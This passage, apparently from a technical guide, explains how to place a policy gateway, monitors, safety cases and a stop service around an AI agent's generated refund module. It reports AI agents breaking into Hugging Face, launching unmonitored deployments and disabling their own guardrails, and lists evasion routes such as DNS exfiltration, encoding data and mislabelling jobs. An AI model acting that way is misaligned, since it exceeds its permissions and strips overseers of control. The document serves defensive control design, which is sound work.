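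Finally, the gate should be the last step before an action takes effect. In a payment example from Zheng and Yang, a policy gateway approves a transfer to a merchant identified by an alias. An adapter, a program that translates requests between systems, then replaces the alias with a bank account number. If the adapter is faulty or hostile, it can insert an attacker's account. A later check may find nothing wrong, because the operation is still the approved one and the adapter's signature is valid. The shop has the same problem if its gateway approves refunds but generated code formats the final request to the provider.

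The simplest solution is for the gateway to send the request itself. If there has to be a step in between, Zheng and Yang require signed evidence from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to that account. The payment system then accepts only a single-use permit for the exact action. Their prototype took a median of 7.2 milliseconds for the whole process and allowed no harmful effects in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best incomplete version allowed them in 65.6%. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, chose the faults themselves, so the result shows that the parts work as designed but doesn't show how often real attacks would fail.

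The shop can test its limits by attempting the following from inside the module's environment:

- pay a test customer directly, using the old key
- connect to an address that isn't on the list, and send data in a DNS request
- issue a gift card for the amount of a rejected refund
- edit the gateway's settings or delete a record from its log.

Every attempt should fail, and the provider's own list should show no payment. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI runs a much larger version of this test, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet and escape the boundaries of its research systems. These boundaries include sandboxes, virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet. OpenAI still monitors the models inside them because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which showed that sandboxes alone were not enough.

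### What a gateway cannot see

Most of the hooks in the shop's inventory can move to the gateway, but some of their contents still have to come from the module:

| Hook | What the gateway can supply | What the module must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Request record | Request ID, order, amount | The reason |
| Approval step | The wait, the display and the approver's name | The reason, shown as the agent's unverified claim |
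| Rejection record | Everything | Nothing |
| Outcome record | Everything, with the payment ID straight from the provider | Nothing |
| Monitor event | The payment details | The agent's reasoning, if the monitor uses it |

The gateway can refuse a request with an empty reason, but it can't check whether a given reason is true. If a rewrite puts "customer request" in every refund, each record will be complete, but the auditor can't tell why each refund was made. So the shop still has to test the reason field on each new version. It could send refund requests with known causes, such as a broken lens or a late delivery, and check that each cause reaches the log.

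Decisions without an effect are harder to cover. When the agent turns a customer down, it makes no payment, so the gateway receives no request. If the shop wants to know whether the agent turns down some customers more often than others, the module has to record its refusals. The payment provider has no list of refusals, so to check the module's record, the shop would have to run test conversations with a known number of expected refusals.

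Operating-system gates have the same difficulty with data. KAIROS can often trace where a value came from by comparing what enters the virtual machine with what leaves it, but Hempel and colleagues assume here that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the value. If a module encodes a customer's address before sending it out, the gate still controls the request but may not detect the address in it.

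The gateway also needs maintenance. The shop can't issue refunds while the gateway is down, and someone has to update it whenever the agent gets a new kind of effect. If a coding agent makes those updates, the gateway becomes a generated module and needs all the checks that the refund module needed. But a gateway with a few hundred lines should rarely change, so people have time to review each change carefully.

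### Jobs that the module starts

A generated module can also start other programs. Suppose the coding agent moves the end-of-day refunds to a separate job on a rented server, and the job uses its own AI agent to sort out disputed orders. The job's payments still pass through the gateway, because only the gateway has the key. But a monitor attached to the original agent's session doesn't cover the new agent. The unmonitored deployments that OpenAI's agents launched had the same gap.

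Closing this gap requires that anything a monitored program starts get the same monitoring and no wider permissions, whether or not the code that starts it asks for them. On a single machine, the isolation can enforce this. KAIROS, for example, treats an agent and all the processes it starts as one unit inside the virtual machine. When an agent starts a job on another machine, the request crosses the isolation boundary once and the job then runs outside it. The shop should therefore count starting a job as an effect, with its own row in the hook inventory. A launch service outside the module's control would attach the monitor and refuse to start the job if it couldn't.

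OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload, according to Help Net Security. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Workloads that have no safety case, or that don't meet its terms, will be terminated automatically, TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports. For the shop's new job, a short version might read:

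```
category:    end-of-day refund jobs
claim:       the monitors receive every refund and the agent's
             full activity, and alerts reach the duty manager
             within 10 minutes
evidence:    200 test refunds matched with monitor events
             the agent's activity matched with an outside record
             marked alert received by the duty manager
valid for:   the reviewed launch settings, tools and recipients
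ends if:     any of these change, or an alert test fails
```

Writing one case per category saves a lot of work, but a job may not fit the case that covers it. For example, an agent could label a job as an end-of-day refund job and give it an extra tool. A program should therefore compare each job's actual settings with the terms of the case, when the job starts and while it runs.

OpenAI already has a system that can enforce part of this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to authorize research jobs. Any research job that runs an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID, which it sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before it answers. When someone orders a job to stop, Control Room marks its ID as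 terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests. If Control Room is down, the engine refuses all requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its research code is decentralized and changes often, while model requests pass through a few central code paths. The shop has the same reason for moving its hooks out of the refund module. Complete mediation, which means that every request goes through the check, matters here too, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

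A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work, because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A stopped job may also keep running, although it gets no more model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This is nearly as good as stopping an agent that needs the model at every step, but a generated module is ordinary code, and the batch route could pay every refund on its list without calling a model. The shop's gateway therefore needs its own stop list so that it can refuse payments from a stopped job.

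The stop order also has to reach any jobs that the stopped job started. If each registers under a new ID, stopping the first job leaves the others running. The launch service should record which job started which, so that one order can stop them all.
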